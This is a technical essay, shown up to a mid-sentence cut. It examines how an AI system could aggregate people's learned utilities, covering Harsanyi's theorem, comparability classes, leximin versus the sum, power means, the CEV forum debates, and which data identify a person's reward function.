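Schmeidler and Kalai's abstract describes the continuity requirement as necessary, but Brandl and Brandt report that Hylland showed in 1980 that the theorem holds without it. Even if dropping continuity did avoid the theorem's conclusion, it would be unattractive for an AI system, because a discontinuous rule can respond sharply to tiny changes in people's utilities, and a system that infers utilities from behaviour will always get them slightly wrong.

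### Harsanyi's weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem in 1955 that at first sight contradicts all this, because it concludes that society should add up von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. It has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences among lotteries satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.
2. Society's preferences among the same lotteries satisfy them too.
3. If everybody is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. This is the Pareto indifference condition.

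It follows that society's utility has the form

$$U(x) = w_1u_1(x) + \dots + w_nu_n(x) + c.$$

To see why, we can describe each lottery by the list of expected utilities it gives the $n$ people. By premise 3, two lotteries with the same list have the same social utility, so social utility is a function of the list alone. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is the average of what the two lotteries would give them, by premise 1, and social utility is the average of the two social utilities, by premise 2. The function must therefore take the average of two lists to the average of their social utilities, and the same holds for weighted averages when the odds are unequal. Only a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant has this property.

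The premises so far allow negative weights. A stronger Pareto condition makes them positive by requiring society to prefer one lottery to another when at least one person does and nobody has the opposite preference.

The theorem excludes some attractive rules, such as choosing whatever is best for the worst-off person. Suppose the three people could also adopt a compromise, E, which everybody rates at 4. This rule would choose E, since A, B and C each leave somebody with a utility of 1. But an equal lottery over A, B and C gives the three people expected utilities of about 6.7, 4.7 and 4.3, so all of them would prefer it to E, and no positive weights on their utilities can rank E first. The rule would still reject the lottery, because each of its outcomes leaves somebody at 1.

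*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* uses the same kind of conflict to argue against adding a term for equality to an AI's objective. The post says readers who dislike weighted sums had "better learn to like it". A commenter replied that critics of a theorem need only say which premise they reject, and the discussion produced a good candidate for the premise to reject.

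In the commenter's example, one agent wants the universe turned into paperclips and the other wants staples. Each would have a 30% chance of winning a fight. An AI that must leave neither agent worse off than the fight would has to prefer an even lottery between paperclips and staples to either outcome for certain. Premise 2 rules out that preference, because it implies that a lottery can't be better than both of its possible outcomes. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) traces a long debate about the theorem and distributional equity back to a 1967 article by Diamond. Someone who thinks a fair chance has value in itself has reason to deny that society's preferences must obey the independence axiom.

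Premise 3 becomes doubtful when people disagree about the facts. The lotteries above have known probabilities. But two people may both favour a risky policy because each is convinced it will turn out their way, in which case at least one of them is mistaken. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes that the theorem fails when the preferences rest on subjective probabilities. The CEV post's author answered that an AI could ask what people would want if they had the AI's better probability estimates. The theorem would then hold, but it would apply to hypothetical preferences.

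Small departures from unanimity are less of a problem. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, shows that if society violates the Pareto conditions by at most a given amount, its utility function differs from a weighted sum of individual utilities by at most half that amount.

### What the theorem leaves open

Harsanyi's theorem establishes that weights exist but does not determine their values. In the three-person example, each of the options A, B and C is best under some set of positive weights, so the theorem does not help the system choose among them.

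Declaring all weights equal doesn't settle the matter either, because rescaling a person's utilities has the same effect as changing their weight. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) notes that one version of the theorem could not guarantee equal weights "without attaching cardinal meaning to the scale of utilities". Harsanyi's premises give the scale no such meaning, since they concern only what people prefer.

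This is also why the theorem is consistent with the impossibility results. As Brandl and Brandt explain, it considers one profile at a time, so society may use one set of weights for today's preferences and an unrelated set if somebody changes their mind. IIA links different profiles, and Harsanyi's theorem has no such condition. But an AI developer who writes the aggregation code in advance must specify how the weights depend on the profile. Fixed weights work only if the utility scales are fixed too, and fixing the scales by rescaling utilities to run from 0 to 1 violates cardinal independence, as policy D showed.

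Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, gave a version of the theorem that covers many profiles, but it drops the invariance requirement, so the result may depend on which utility numbers represent the same preferences. Brandl and Brandt point out that this brings in interpersonal comparisons. *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) starts from normalised utilities and derives a weighted sum in which each person's weight depends only on that person's own preferences. It too leaves the sizes of the weights open.

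### Does the sum measure well-being?

Sen denied that the sum would be the total well-being that utilitarians want to maximise, even if somebody settled the weights. The difficulty is that a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility combines how good the outcomes are for a person with their attitude to risk. The economist John Weymark re-examined the dispute in 1991.

Person 1 is indifferent between B and a gamble with an 8/9 chance of A and a 1/9 chance of C. B may be almost as good for them as A, or it may be much worse, with a well-being of 2 where A gives 10 and C gives 1, and Person 1 hates gambling. Both possibilities lead to the same choices and hence to the same von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. If the other numbers in the example measure well-being on a common scale, total well-being in the second case is highest for C, at 14, compared with 13 for both A and B, but Harsanyi's sum with equal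 weights would still pick B.

According to *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023), Luce and Raiffa warned in 1957 against reading von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities as strengths of preference. Harsanyi and Sen argued about this in the journal *Theory and Decision* in the 1970s. Alt's alternative theory starts from judgments about whether one change matters more to a person than another, without gambles. The paper proves that if Harsanyi's theorem and a corresponding theorem for Alt's utilities both hold in the setting it studies, the two kinds of utility coincide.

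A defender of Harsanyi could take this as support for measuring strength of preference with lotteries. The paper also draws the opposite lesson, that if the two kinds of utility ought to differ, one of Harsanyi's axioms may be inadequate. The mathematics is consistent with both readings. Evidence that the same people give matching answers to questions about lotteries and questions about strength of preference would help, but it wouldn't show how one person's utilities compare with another's.

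Sen complained in part that Harsanyi had no version of the theorem for many profiles. Mongin answers that part of the complaint, but his work does not show that the utilities measure well-being. Mongin judges that the theorem achieves something significant but that its ethical message is hard to summarise.

A developer could instead give up the utilitarian interpretation. If an AI system is supposed to serve people's preferences, it should respect Person 1's dislike of gambling. None of the premises of Harsanyi's theorem is about well-being. This is the better defence for value learning, but it does not justify any particular set of weights.

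### A dispute about coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed building AI on what people would want if they were better informed. The proposal (CEV) needs a way to combine people's wishes where they still differ. Two posts on the forum LessWrong discuss whether Arrow's theorem rules this out.

lukeprog (2011), in *Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, argued that it does not. Arrow's theorem concerns rankings, the post says, but neuroscience has found that the brain encodes preferences cardinally, in a natural unit of action potentials per second. An AI could therefore satisfy Arrow's criteria by using these cardinal preferences.

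Sen's theorem shows that cardinal preferences measured on a separate scale for each person are not enough to aggregate their values. The commenter Wei Dai pointed out that each person's preferences correspond to an infinite family of equivalent utility functions, and that there is no obvious natural way to combine two such families. A person's brain may happen to use one of these functions internally, but Wei Dai thought it "morally indefensible" to aggregate on that basis.

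If the natural unit were shared, so that a firing rate of 50 per second meant the same in everybody's brain, the scales would not be private, the invariance requirement would no longer hold and Sen's theorem would not apply. But the post offers evidence only about how each brain encodes its own preferences, not about whether they are comparable between people. Another commenter, roystgnr, imagined someone modifying their own brain to multiply all their utilities by 100. Their decisions would stay the same, but they would gain far more influence over any collective decision. lukeprog conceded that he did not know how to solve the aggregation problem and said that it went beyond the post.

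*A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013) took the opposite side. It cited Schmeidler and Kalai's theorem to show that cardinal preferences don't escape the impossibility, which is correct if each person's utilities are on a private scale. It then concluded that CEV could escape only by modelling human preferences without a continuity axiom. This conclusion confuses two continuity conditions. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axiom is about one person's preferences among lotteries, whereas the theorem's condition is about how the aggregation rule responds when people's preferences change. The commenter Nisan correctly described the theorem's condition as a requirement on the aggregation.

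Yudkowsky asked in the comments what would go wrong if one added everybody's utility functions and ignored scaling. Qiaochu Yuan answered that the theorem does not cover this case, since it treats utility functions that differ only in scale and zero point as the same. Its framework allows utilities to be added only after normalisation, and the result violates cardinal independence. Treating the raw numbers as meaningful avoids the theorem but allows utility monsters, people whose numbers are so large that the sum favours them over everyone else. The commenter gwern added that people would have an incentive to become utility monsters.

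Qiaochu Yuan also suggested that Harsanyi's theorem was more relevant to CEV than Arrow's. It does more to specify what the AI's objective should look like, and it narrows the disagreement to the weights. The post on Harsanyi's theorem proposed dealing with a utility monster by multiplying its utility function by a small coefficient. That works mathematically, but somebody has to decide who counts as a monster and how small the coefficient should be, and people's choices between lotteries don't determine either.

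## Kinds of comparability and the rule each one permits

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights because nothing in people's choices ties one person's scale to another's. An AI system could relate the scales if it learned who is better off than whom, whose gain is larger, or both. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, regard such richer information as the most promising escape from Arrow's theorem. From the 1970s on, economists worked out which aggregation rules each kind of information permits.

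### Invariance requirements

Let $X$ be a set of at least three options, and let $u_i(x)$ be the utility of person $i$ under option $x$. A social welfare functional $F$ assigns a social ordering $F(u)$ of the options to each profile $u$ of all $n$ people's utility functions.

An invariance requirement specifies which transformations of a utility profile lose no meaningful information. If permitted functions $\varphi_1, \dots, \varphi_n$ turn profile $u$ into $v$, with $v_i(x) = \varphi_i(u_i(x))$ for every person $i$ and option $x$, then the aggregation rule $F$ must satisfy $F(v) = F(u)$. A statement about utilities is meaningful if no permitted transformation changes whether it is true. Permitting more transformations therefore leaves fewer meaningful statements and fewer usable rules.

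The classification below follows d’Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*. The meaningful statements come from the three-person example.

| Information | Permitted transformations | A meaningful statement | Rules characterised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, non-comparable | $\varphi_i(u_i)$, a separate increasing function for each person | Person 1 prefers A to B. | Dictatorship |
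| Cardinal, non-comparable | $a_i + b_i u_i$, with $b_i > 0$ | For Person 1, the step from C to B is 8/9 of the step from C to A. | Dictatorship |
| Level-comparable | $\varphi(u_i)$, one increasing function for everybody | Under B, Person 1 is better off than Person 3. | Leximin and leximax |
| Unit-comparable | $a_i + b u_i$, with $b > 0$ | Moving from A to B helps Person 2 nine times as much as it hurts Person 1. | Sum |
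| Fully comparable cardinal | $a + b u_i$, with $b > 0$ | Person 1's lead over Person 3 under B is eight times what Person 1 loses by moving from A to B. | Sum, leximin and leximax |
| Ratio scale, comparable | $b u_i$, with $b > 0$ | Under A, Person 1 is five times as well off as Person 3. | Power means |
| Ratio scale, non-comparable | $b_i u_i$, with $b_i > 0$ | Person 1 is ten times as well off under A as under C. | Product |

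The last column depends on further conditions. Every row assumes an unrestricted domain, IIA and a Pareto condition. The rows below the dictatorships also assume anonymity, meaning that the social ordering stays the same if people exchange utility functions. The rows for level-comparable, fully comparable and comparable ratio-scale utilities also assume separability, meaning that the utilities of people who are indifferent between all the options don't affect the social ordering. The ratio-scale rows apply to positive utilities, and the result for power means also assumes continuity.

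Level comparability and unit comparability are independent of each other. Someone can know that Person 1 is better off than Person 3 without knowing whose gain from a policy is larger, and the reverse is also possible. Full comparability includes both kinds of knowledge.

Level comparability requires only a single ranking of positions such as "being Person 1 under policy B", with no information about strength of preference. With three people and three policies, there are nine positions. If no two are equally good, they can be ranked in 9! = 362,880 ways, whereas the same people's separate rankings of the policies form only 216 profiles. This information is ordinal, yet it permits rules that are not dictatorships. Arrow's impossibility therefore comes from the lack of comparisons between people rather than from ordinal information alone.

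A common zero point helps only if it is fixed, as it is on a ratio scale. Suppose everybody's scale starts at the same place, but nobody knows where that is and the units are private. The permitted transformations would be $a + b_i u_i$. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, proved that this is no better than having fully private scales. To see why, double Person 2's numbers, subtract 40 from everybody's, halve Person 2's and add 40 back to everybody's. Every step is permitted. The others end up where they started, but Person 2's numbers have risen by 20, so the zero points are no longer aligned.

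### What independence and Pareto settle in advance

The 1977 theorems use the strong Pareto condition. If an option is at least as good as another for everybody, it must rank at least as high, and if it is also strictly better for somebody, it must rank higher. Two options that give every person the same utility must therefore tie.

Together with IIA, this makes the names of the options irrelevant. Suppose options $x$ and $y$ give the lists of utilities $a$ and $b$ in one profile, while $w$ and $z$ give the same two lists in another. Take a third profile in which $x$ and $w$ both give $a$, and $y$ and $z$ both give $b$. There, society is indifferent between $x$ and $w$ and between $y$ and $z$, so by transitivity it orders $x$ and $y$ as it orders $w$ and $z$. By IIA, society then orders $x$ and $y$ in the first profile as it orders $w$ and $z$ in the second. A slightly longer argument covers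 cases where the two pairs share an option. The social welfare functional thus reduces to one ordering of lists of $n$ numbers.

Such a rule ignores whether a policy violates somebody's rights, unless the violation affects utilities. The economist Kevin Roberts showed in 1980 that weakening the Pareto condition makes little difference. Under IIA, weak Pareto and a mild continuity condition, there is a function $W$ of the utilities such that society strictly prefers $x$ to $y$ whenever $W$ is higher for $x$. Other considerations can only break ties in $W$. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, welcome this result because it limits an AI agent's own judgement to breaking ties. But it also prevents a developer from building in protections that override utilities.

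### Comparable gains and the sum

Under unit comparability, gains and losses in utility can be compared between people, but utility levels cannot. In 1977, d'Aspremont and Gevers proved that, under this assumption, ranking options by the sum of utilities is the only social welfare functional that satisfies IIA, strong Pareto and anonymity on an unrestricted domain. Their proof adapts an argument by John Milnor about decisions under uncertainty.

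The proof first shows that two options with equal sums must tie. For example, policy A gives the three people 10, 1 and 2, and a compromise policy F gives them 4, 4 and 5. Both lists add up to 13.

| Step | A | F |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10, 1, 2 | 4, 4, 5 |
| Sort each list | 1, 2, 10 | 4, 4, 5 |
| Subtract the smaller number in each position from both | 0, 0, 5 | 3, 2, 0 |
| Sort again | 0, 0, 5 | 0, 2, 3 |
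| Subtract again | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 2, 0 |
| Sort again | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 2 |
| Subtract again | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Sorting the lists does not affect the social ranking, because of anonymity. Suppose society ranked the list (10, 1, 2) above (1, 10, 2). If Persons 1 and 2 exchanged utility functions, the option that had the first list would have the second, and vice versa. Anonymity requires the social order of the two options to stay the same, so (1, 10, 2) would now rank above (10, 1, 2). This contradicts the original ranking, since the social ranking depends only on the lists, so the two lists must tie.

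The invariance requirement lets us subtract any constant from a person's utilities without changing how the options rank, as long as we subtract it from both options. After these subtractions, A and F have identical lists of utilities and therefore tie, so they must also have tied at the start.

If one option has a larger sum, we can lower everybody's utility under it by the same amount until the sums are equal. The lowered version ties with the other option, and by strong Pareto the original is better than the lowered version. The option with the larger sum is therefore better. The proof doesn't rescale utilities, so the sum would be the only possible rule even if utility had an absolute unit, as long as levels couldn't be compared between people.

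Their 2002 chapter gives a version without anonymity. A continuous rule must then be a weighted sum with fixed, non-negative weights, and strong Pareto makes all the weights positive. These weights resemble Harsanyi's, except that the same weights apply to every profile.

Suppose the units are private as well. If two people had positive weights and disagreed about two options, multiplying one person's utilities by a large enough number would reverse the social ranking of those options. The invariance requirement for private scales forbids this, so all the weight must go to one person. This is another way to reach Sen's impossibility result for cardinal utilities. A common unit allows several people to count and gives equal weights a definite meaning.

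Critics such as the philosopher John Rawls object that the sum of utilities ignores how utility is distributed. D'Aspremont and Gevers point out that this is unavoidable under unit comparability. If utility levels cannot be compared between people, a rule cannot favour the badly off, because there is no way to identify them. The sum may still favour equal incomes if extra money matters less to people the more they have.

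### Comparable levels and leximin

Leximin compares the worst-off person under one option with the worst-off person under the other, who may be somebody else. It selects the option whose worst-off person is better off. If the two are equally well off, it compares the second worst off, and so on. Leximax does the same, starting from the best off.

For level-comparable utilities, d'Aspremont and Gevers proved that leximin is the only social welfare functional on an unrestricted domain that satisfies IIA, strong Pareto, anonymity, separability and a minimal equity condition, which only rules out leximax. Characterizing the sum didn't require assuming separability, because unit comparability already implies it.

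The central case in the proof is a conflict between two people when everyone else is indifferent. Suppose a change raises the worse-off person from 1 to 2 and lowers the better-off person from 10 to 3, which leaves the first person still worse off. Applying the same increasing function to both people's numbers can turn these changes into a rise from 1 to 9 and a fall from 10 to 9.5. If only levels are comparable, the two cases contain the same information, so society must decide them the same way.

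Society can't be indifferent in such cases. If it were, it would have to remain indifferent when the worse-off person's gain grew slightly, since the pattern would be the same, but under strong Pareto the larger gain is better. Society must therefore side with the worse-off person in every such conflict, which leads to leximin, or with the better-off person in every one, which leads to leximax.

Leximin is extreme in that it ranks giving a million people 1.1 each above giving one person 1 and everybody else 10. d'Aspremont and Gevers compare it to a dictatorship in which the dictator is whoever is worst off, rather than a named individual, because the worst off get their way even against everyone else together. Still, leximin and the sum both satisfy all of Arrow's conditions, so either kind of comparability is enough for the mathematical part of premise 3, that comparable utilities permit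 acceptable rules.

Dropping separability allows more rules, such as ranking options by the utility of the median person, which requires comparing only utility levels. But suppose Person 1 has utility 2 under $x$ and 3 under $y$, Person 2 has 8 under $x$ and 7 under $y$, and Person 3 is equally well off under both. If Person 3 has 0, the medians are 2 under $x$ and 3 under $y$, so $y$ wins. If Person 3 has 10, the medians are 8 and 7, so $x$ wins. The ranking therefore depends on how well off Person 3 is, even though the choice doesn't affect them.

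Separability also has a practical advantage for an AI system that serves millions of people, because the system can ignore everyone who is indifferent between two policies when it compares them. But someone who cares about inequality across society may think the position of unaffected people is relevant.

### Shifting and stretching the numbers

The three-person example shows what each rule needs. Suppose we add 20 to all of Person 2's utilities, perhaps because their questionnaire used a scale from 20 to 30.

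| | A | B | C | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sum | 13 | 20 | 14 | B, C, A |
| Original utilities, worst off first | 1, 2, 10 | 1, 9, 10 | 1, 3, 10 | B, C, A |
| Sum after adding 20 to Person 2 | 33 | 40 | 34 | B, C, A |
| Utilities after adding 20 to Person 2, worst off first | 2, 10, 21 | 1, 9, 30 | 1, 10, 23 | A, C, B |

The sum orders the policies as before, because all three totals have risen by 20. The leximin order is completely reversed. Person 2 used to be the worst off under A, with a utility of 1. Now Person 3 is the worst off under A, with a utility of 2, which is higher than the lowest utility under B or C.

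With the original numbers, any rule that satisfies anonymity and strong Pareto gives the order B, C, A. In the sorted lists, B is at least as good as C in every position, and C is at least as good as A. If these numbers were fully comparable, developers could agree on B without agreeing on a theory of distribution.

Stretching a shared utility scale unevenly can change which option the sum favours, but not which one leximin chooses. Suppose one option gives two people utilities of 4 and 4, and another gives them 9 and 0. The sum favours the second option by 9 to 8. Taking square roots gives 2 and 2 for the first option and 3 and 0 for the second, so the sum now favours the first by 4 to 3. Leximin chooses the first option both times, because taking square roots does not change who is better off than whom. A value learning method that orders people's levels correctly but distorts the sizes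 of differences would be safe to use with leximin but not with the sum.

Leximin is nevertheless sensitive to small errors. The worst-off person has a utility of exactly 1 under all three original policies, so if the system estimated Person 2's utility from A as 1.01 instead of 1, leximin would switch from B to A, while the sum would barely change. Leximin needs a less demanding kind of information, but that information may have to be more accurate. D'Aspremont and Gevers considered whether leximin might reduce the cost of gathering information. They thought any such saving was illusory once interpersonal comparisons are allowed at all, and that full comparability would then be the natural assumption.

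### Levels and gains together

The 1977 paper left open which rules besides the sum and leximin satisfy the same conditions under full comparability. Deschamps and Gevers (1978) showed in *Leximin and utilitarian rules* that there are essentially none. If there are at least three people and utilities are fully comparable, a social welfare functional that satisfies IIA, strong Pareto, anonymity, separability and minimal equity on an unrestricted domain must be either leximin or a version of the sum. Such a version always ranks the option with the larger sum higher, but it may break ties between equal sums.

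Surprisingly, there is no compromise between leximin and the sum. Adding continuity rules out leximin, which is discontinuous, and leaves only the sum, with equal sums ranked as ties.

Separability excludes the compromises. Without it, a rule could give twice as much weight to the worse off of two people as to the better off. Utilities of 4 and 4 would then score 12, while 9 and 0 would score only 9, so the rule would choose the equal option without ignoring the size of anybody's gain. Rank-weighted sums like this need full comparability, since they use levels to assign the weights and differences to calculate the sum. With three or more people, they violate separability, as the median does, because an unaffected person's position can change other people's ranks and hence their weights.

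The 2002 chapter describes an even larger family of rules for developers who cannot settle on one set of weights. Each rule takes a set of candidate weights, computes an option's weighted average under each candidate and scores the option by the lowest result. With one candidate, this is an ordinary weighted sum. With all possible candidates, it ranks options by the worst-off person alone. d'Aspremont and Gevers call this abundance of rules "an embarrassment of riches". Full comparability permits so many rules that further ethical conditions have to narrow them down, whereas private scales permit too few.

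### Ratio scales and power means

Power means offer another kind of compromise. For positive utilities, the power mean with exponent $q$ is

$$W_q(x) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i(x)^q\right)^{1/q}.$$

When $q = 1$, the power mean of people's utilities is the ordinary average, which ranks options the same way the sum does. The power mean approaches the geometric mean as $q$ approaches 0, the utility of the worst-off person as $q$ falls towards minus infinity, and the utility of the best-off person as $q$ grows towards infinity.

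One pair of utilities is 4 and 4, and another is 9 and 1. The first pair has a power mean of 4 for every $q$. The second has a power mean of 5 for $q = 1$, 4 for $q = 1/2$ and 3 for $q = 0$. So the rule ranks the unequal pair higher if $q$ is above 1/2 and the equal pair higher if $q$ is below it.

On a comparable ratio scale with at least three people, power means are the only rules that satisfy IIA, strong Pareto, anonymity, separability and continuity. Separability and continuity imply that society ranks options by a sum $\sum_i g(u_i)$, where $g$ is the same for everybody because of anonymity. On this scale, multiplying all utilities by the same positive number must not change the ranking, so $g$ must be a power or the logarithm, up to a multiple and an added constant.

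All of these rules except the sum and the limiting cases need a meaningful zero. Adding 10 to every number in the last example changes the pairs to 14 and 14 against 19 and 11. With $q = 0$, the equal pair won by 4 to 3 before the change, but the unequal pair now wins by about 14.5 to 14. Anyone using one of these power means must therefore be able to say what a utility of 0 stands for.

If the ratio scales are private, only $q = 0$ remains, which means ranking options by the product of utilities. Multiplying one person's utilities by 10 multiplies every option's product by 10, so the order stays the same.

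### What the choice of rule requires of value learning

To use the sum, a developer must learn how large people's gains and losses are in a common unit, but not how well off anybody is. Leximin requires learning who would be better off than whom, but not the sizes of gains. A power mean with a finite exponent other than 0 or 1 requires both kinds of information and a zero point. With an exponent of 0, which ranks options by the product of utilities, each person's utilities need a meaningful zero but can be in a different unit for each person. A system that has learned only comparable differences therefore can't be switched to leximin later without collecting new information, and one that has learned only levels can't compute the sum.

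Learning more than a rule requires does no harm. A developer with fully comparable utilities may still choose the sum because they think levels are morally irrelevant. But the theorems take the utilities as given. For an AI system, value learning is what d'Aspremont and Gevers call the "preparation stage". They acknowledge that somebody must select comparable utility functions at this stage, and that others may disagree with the selection.

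Berdoz and Wattenhofer explicitly connect the choice of rule to information. They imagine an AI agent that makes decisions for a society, such as setting tax rates. The agent uses a world model to predict the effects of its actions and asks a sample of people for their utilities in the predicted states. They define the agent as aligned if it maximises the expected total of $W_q$ over time, with later periods counting less. A policy is "probably approximately aligned" if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable total. They prove that such a policy exists for any finite $q$ if the world model is accurate enough.

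Their table assigns $q = 1$ to unit comparability, plus or minus infinity to level comparability, all three values to full comparability and every $q$ to comparable ratio scales. It leaves out the median and the rank-weighted sums, which satisfy all the conditions the table lists, so a developer has more options than the table shows. The main text relies on "additional small technical assumptions", but excluding these rules requires separability, which is an ethical commitment.

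In the table, level comparability permits only infinite values of $q$, but the existence theorem covers only finite ones. The theorem's guarantee therefore doesn't apply to a system that has learned only who is better off than whom. The paper does not discuss this consequence.

An agent that averages over uncertain outcomes needs cardinal information even if it cares only about the worst-off person. Suppose one action certainly leaves the worst-off person with a value of 4, while another leaves them with 9 or 0 with equal probability. The second action has the higher expected value, 4.5 against 4. If every value is replaced by its square root, the first action has the higher expected value, 2 against 1.5. Level comparability permits this transformation, so it does not determine which action is better.

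The choice of $q$ also affects how many people the agent must ask. With $q = 1$, the paper's bound requires at most $2K$ people however large the population, where $K$ is the number of simulated outcomes per action. If the rule depends only on the worst-off person, and one person is uniquely worst off, a sample of 2,000 from a population of a million has a 99.8% chance of missing that person.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer assume that everybody reports utilities as positive numbers within the same fixed bounds and that the meaning of the numbers does not change over time. They stress that a common range does not make the numbers comparable, and they leave the question of what kind of information the numbers contain to philosophy. They guarantee that the agent comes close to maximising $W_q$, but whether $W_q$ measures social welfare depends on an assumption that the survey does not test.

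*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) aggregates ethical theories instead of people, and explicitly assumes that the theories' ratings are on one comparable ratio scale. In its example, a firefighting robot must choose between two rooms. A utilitarian theory with a weight of 0.99 rates the left room −1 and the right room −2, while a duty-based theory with a weight of 0.01 rates them −10,000 and −1,000. The weighted averages are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the theory with 1% of the weight determines the choice.

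Szabo and colleagues propose the weighted median as one alternative. It selects the left room, since the utilitarian theory holds most of the weight. The median uses only levels, so it needs much weaker information than the paper assumes. Dividing the duty-based ratings by 10,000 would switch the average's choice to the left room, while the median would select the left room either way. With the median, we don't need to know how large one theory's unit is relative to the other's.

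In *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) take the utilities as given and learn the rule. They want to infer what a decision maker, such as a public health official during the Covid-19 pandemic, was trying to maximise. The data include the utility that each decision would give to each of $d$ individuals, and either a social welfare score for each decision or the official's choices between pairs of decisions. The method fits a weighted power mean by estimating the exponent and, if they are unknown, the individuals' weights. With pairwise choices, the data needed grow in proportion to $\log d$ if the weights are known and $d \log d$ if they are not.

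The method assumes that all utilities are positive and lie within one common range, and the paper justifies power means partly by scale invariance. In effect, the method treats the data as a comparable ratio scale. If that is wrong, the fitted rule may still predict the official's choices but misrepresent the official's values. Suppose the true exponent is 1 and the data record one person's utilities in a unit half as large as everyone else's, which doubles that person's numbers. Halving the person's weight relative to the others' would fit the same choices equally well. A low weight could therefore mean that the official cared less about this person, or only that the person's utilities were recorded in a smaller unit.

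An error in the zero point distorts the inferred exponent. An official who chooses 4 and 4 over 9 and 1 appears to have an exponent below 1/2. If every recorded utility were 10 points higher, the same choice would imply an exponent below about −0.87, and the official would seem much more averse to inequality. Learning somebody's attitude to inequality from their decisions therefore requires knowing what the utilities measure, including where their zero lies.

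## What can be learned about one person's utilities

Many different utility functions can lead to the same behaviour, so an AI system that observes only a person's behaviour may be unable to tell which is correct. Economists call this the problem of identification. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes it as the question of whether data can distinguish the true model from alternatives that would produce the same observations. If the data can't, more data of the same kind won't help.

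For each source of data, we can also ask which transformations of a person's utilities would leave the data unchanged. If one of these transformations changes the result of an aggregation rule, the result depends on which of several equally good fits the learning algorithm happens to return.

| Data from one person | Transformations that leave the data unchanged |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations of optimal behaviour | Positive scaling, reward shaping and many changes to the options the person never takes |
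| Comparisons without noise | Any increasing function |
| Choices between lotteries | $au + b$, with $a > 0$ |
| Choice frequencies under the Bradley-Terry model | $au + b$, if the noise scale is also multiplied by $a$ |
| Willingness to pay | $au + b$, if the value of a dollar to the person is also multiplied by $a$ |

### What demonstrations leave open

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would make a person's observed actions optimal. If Person 1 is free to choose among policies A, B and C and always chooses A, every utility function with A at the top fits. The choice doesn't show how B compares with C. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt et al., 2026) illustrates this gap with a similar example of three actions. The choice also doesn't show the scale of the utilities, because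 multiplying them all by 10 leaves A at the top.

Even a reward of zero everywhere fits a person's behavior, because every action is then optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) excludes this solution by assuming that the person sometimes takes each of the optimal actions, so any action they never take must be worse. If that assumption is wrong, it does little harm in a system that serves only this person, since the system still won't treat a bad action as optimal. It does more harm when the system combines several people's values. Someone who always takes the same one of two equally good routes out of habit would appear to prefer it, and the system would weigh that apparent preference against the real preferences of others.

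Tasks with several steps add another ambiguity, known as reward shaping. Give every state $s$ an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$r'(s,s') = r(s,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the factor by which each later step counts less than the one before. When we add up the rewards along a path, the potential of each state on the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. If final states have a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Every path from the same start therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the best path stays the best. Two drivers might both want to get home soon, while one of them also enjoys every kilometre of progress and equally dislikes every kilometre in the wrong direction. Without discounting, they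 would take the same route.

From a common starting state, shaping adds the same constant to a person's total reward under every policy, so it doesn't change which policy has the highest sum across people. But the constant can differ between people and change who appears to be worst off, so leximin can't rely on totals learned from demonstrations. Multiplying everyone's rewards by the same positive factor doesn't change which policy either rule chooses, but both rules become unreliable if each person's rewards have a separate unknown scale.

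### Comparisons without noise

Someone who never makes a mistake when comparing options reveals only how they rank the options. Whitfill and Slocum prove an impossibility theorem about what this implies for training a language model. Their proof needs only two models that differ on two prompts, with model 1 giving the better response to prompt 1 and model 2 giving the better response to prompt 2.

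Suppose the improvement on prompt 1 is worth 5 to the developer and the improvement on prompt 2 is worth 1. The developer then prefers model 1. If the values are swapped, the developer prefers model 2. But the better response to each prompt is the same in both cases, so comparing responses produces identical datasets. A training algorithm that receives only this dataset must return the same model in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. More comparisons of responses can't help, because both sets of values give the same answer to every one.

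Comparisons between whole models would contain the missing information. A model assigns a probability to each response to each prompt, so choosing between models is like choosing between lotteries. Whitfill and Slocum prove that a complete set of such preferences, if they satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, determines the reward $r(x,y)$ of response $y$ to prompt $x$ up to

$$a\,r(x,y) + b(x), \qquad a > 0.$$

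The constant $b(x)$ can differ between prompts because every model has to respond to every prompt, so the constants add the same amount to every model's total. The scale factor $a$ must be the same for all prompts, since otherwise the trade-offs between prompts would change. The result is a cardinal utility on a private scale, like the one that lotteries over policies A, B and C produce. Eliciting it through such lotteries is rarely practical, though. Whitfill and Slocum estimate that a person might need weeks to decide which of two commercial language models they prefer.

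### Choice frequencies and the noise scale

The theorem assumes that comparisons contain no noise. Real people sometimes choose the option they like less, especially when the two are close, and the Bradley-Terry model uses these inconsistencies to estimate how far apart the options are. In this model, the probability that a person chooses A over B is

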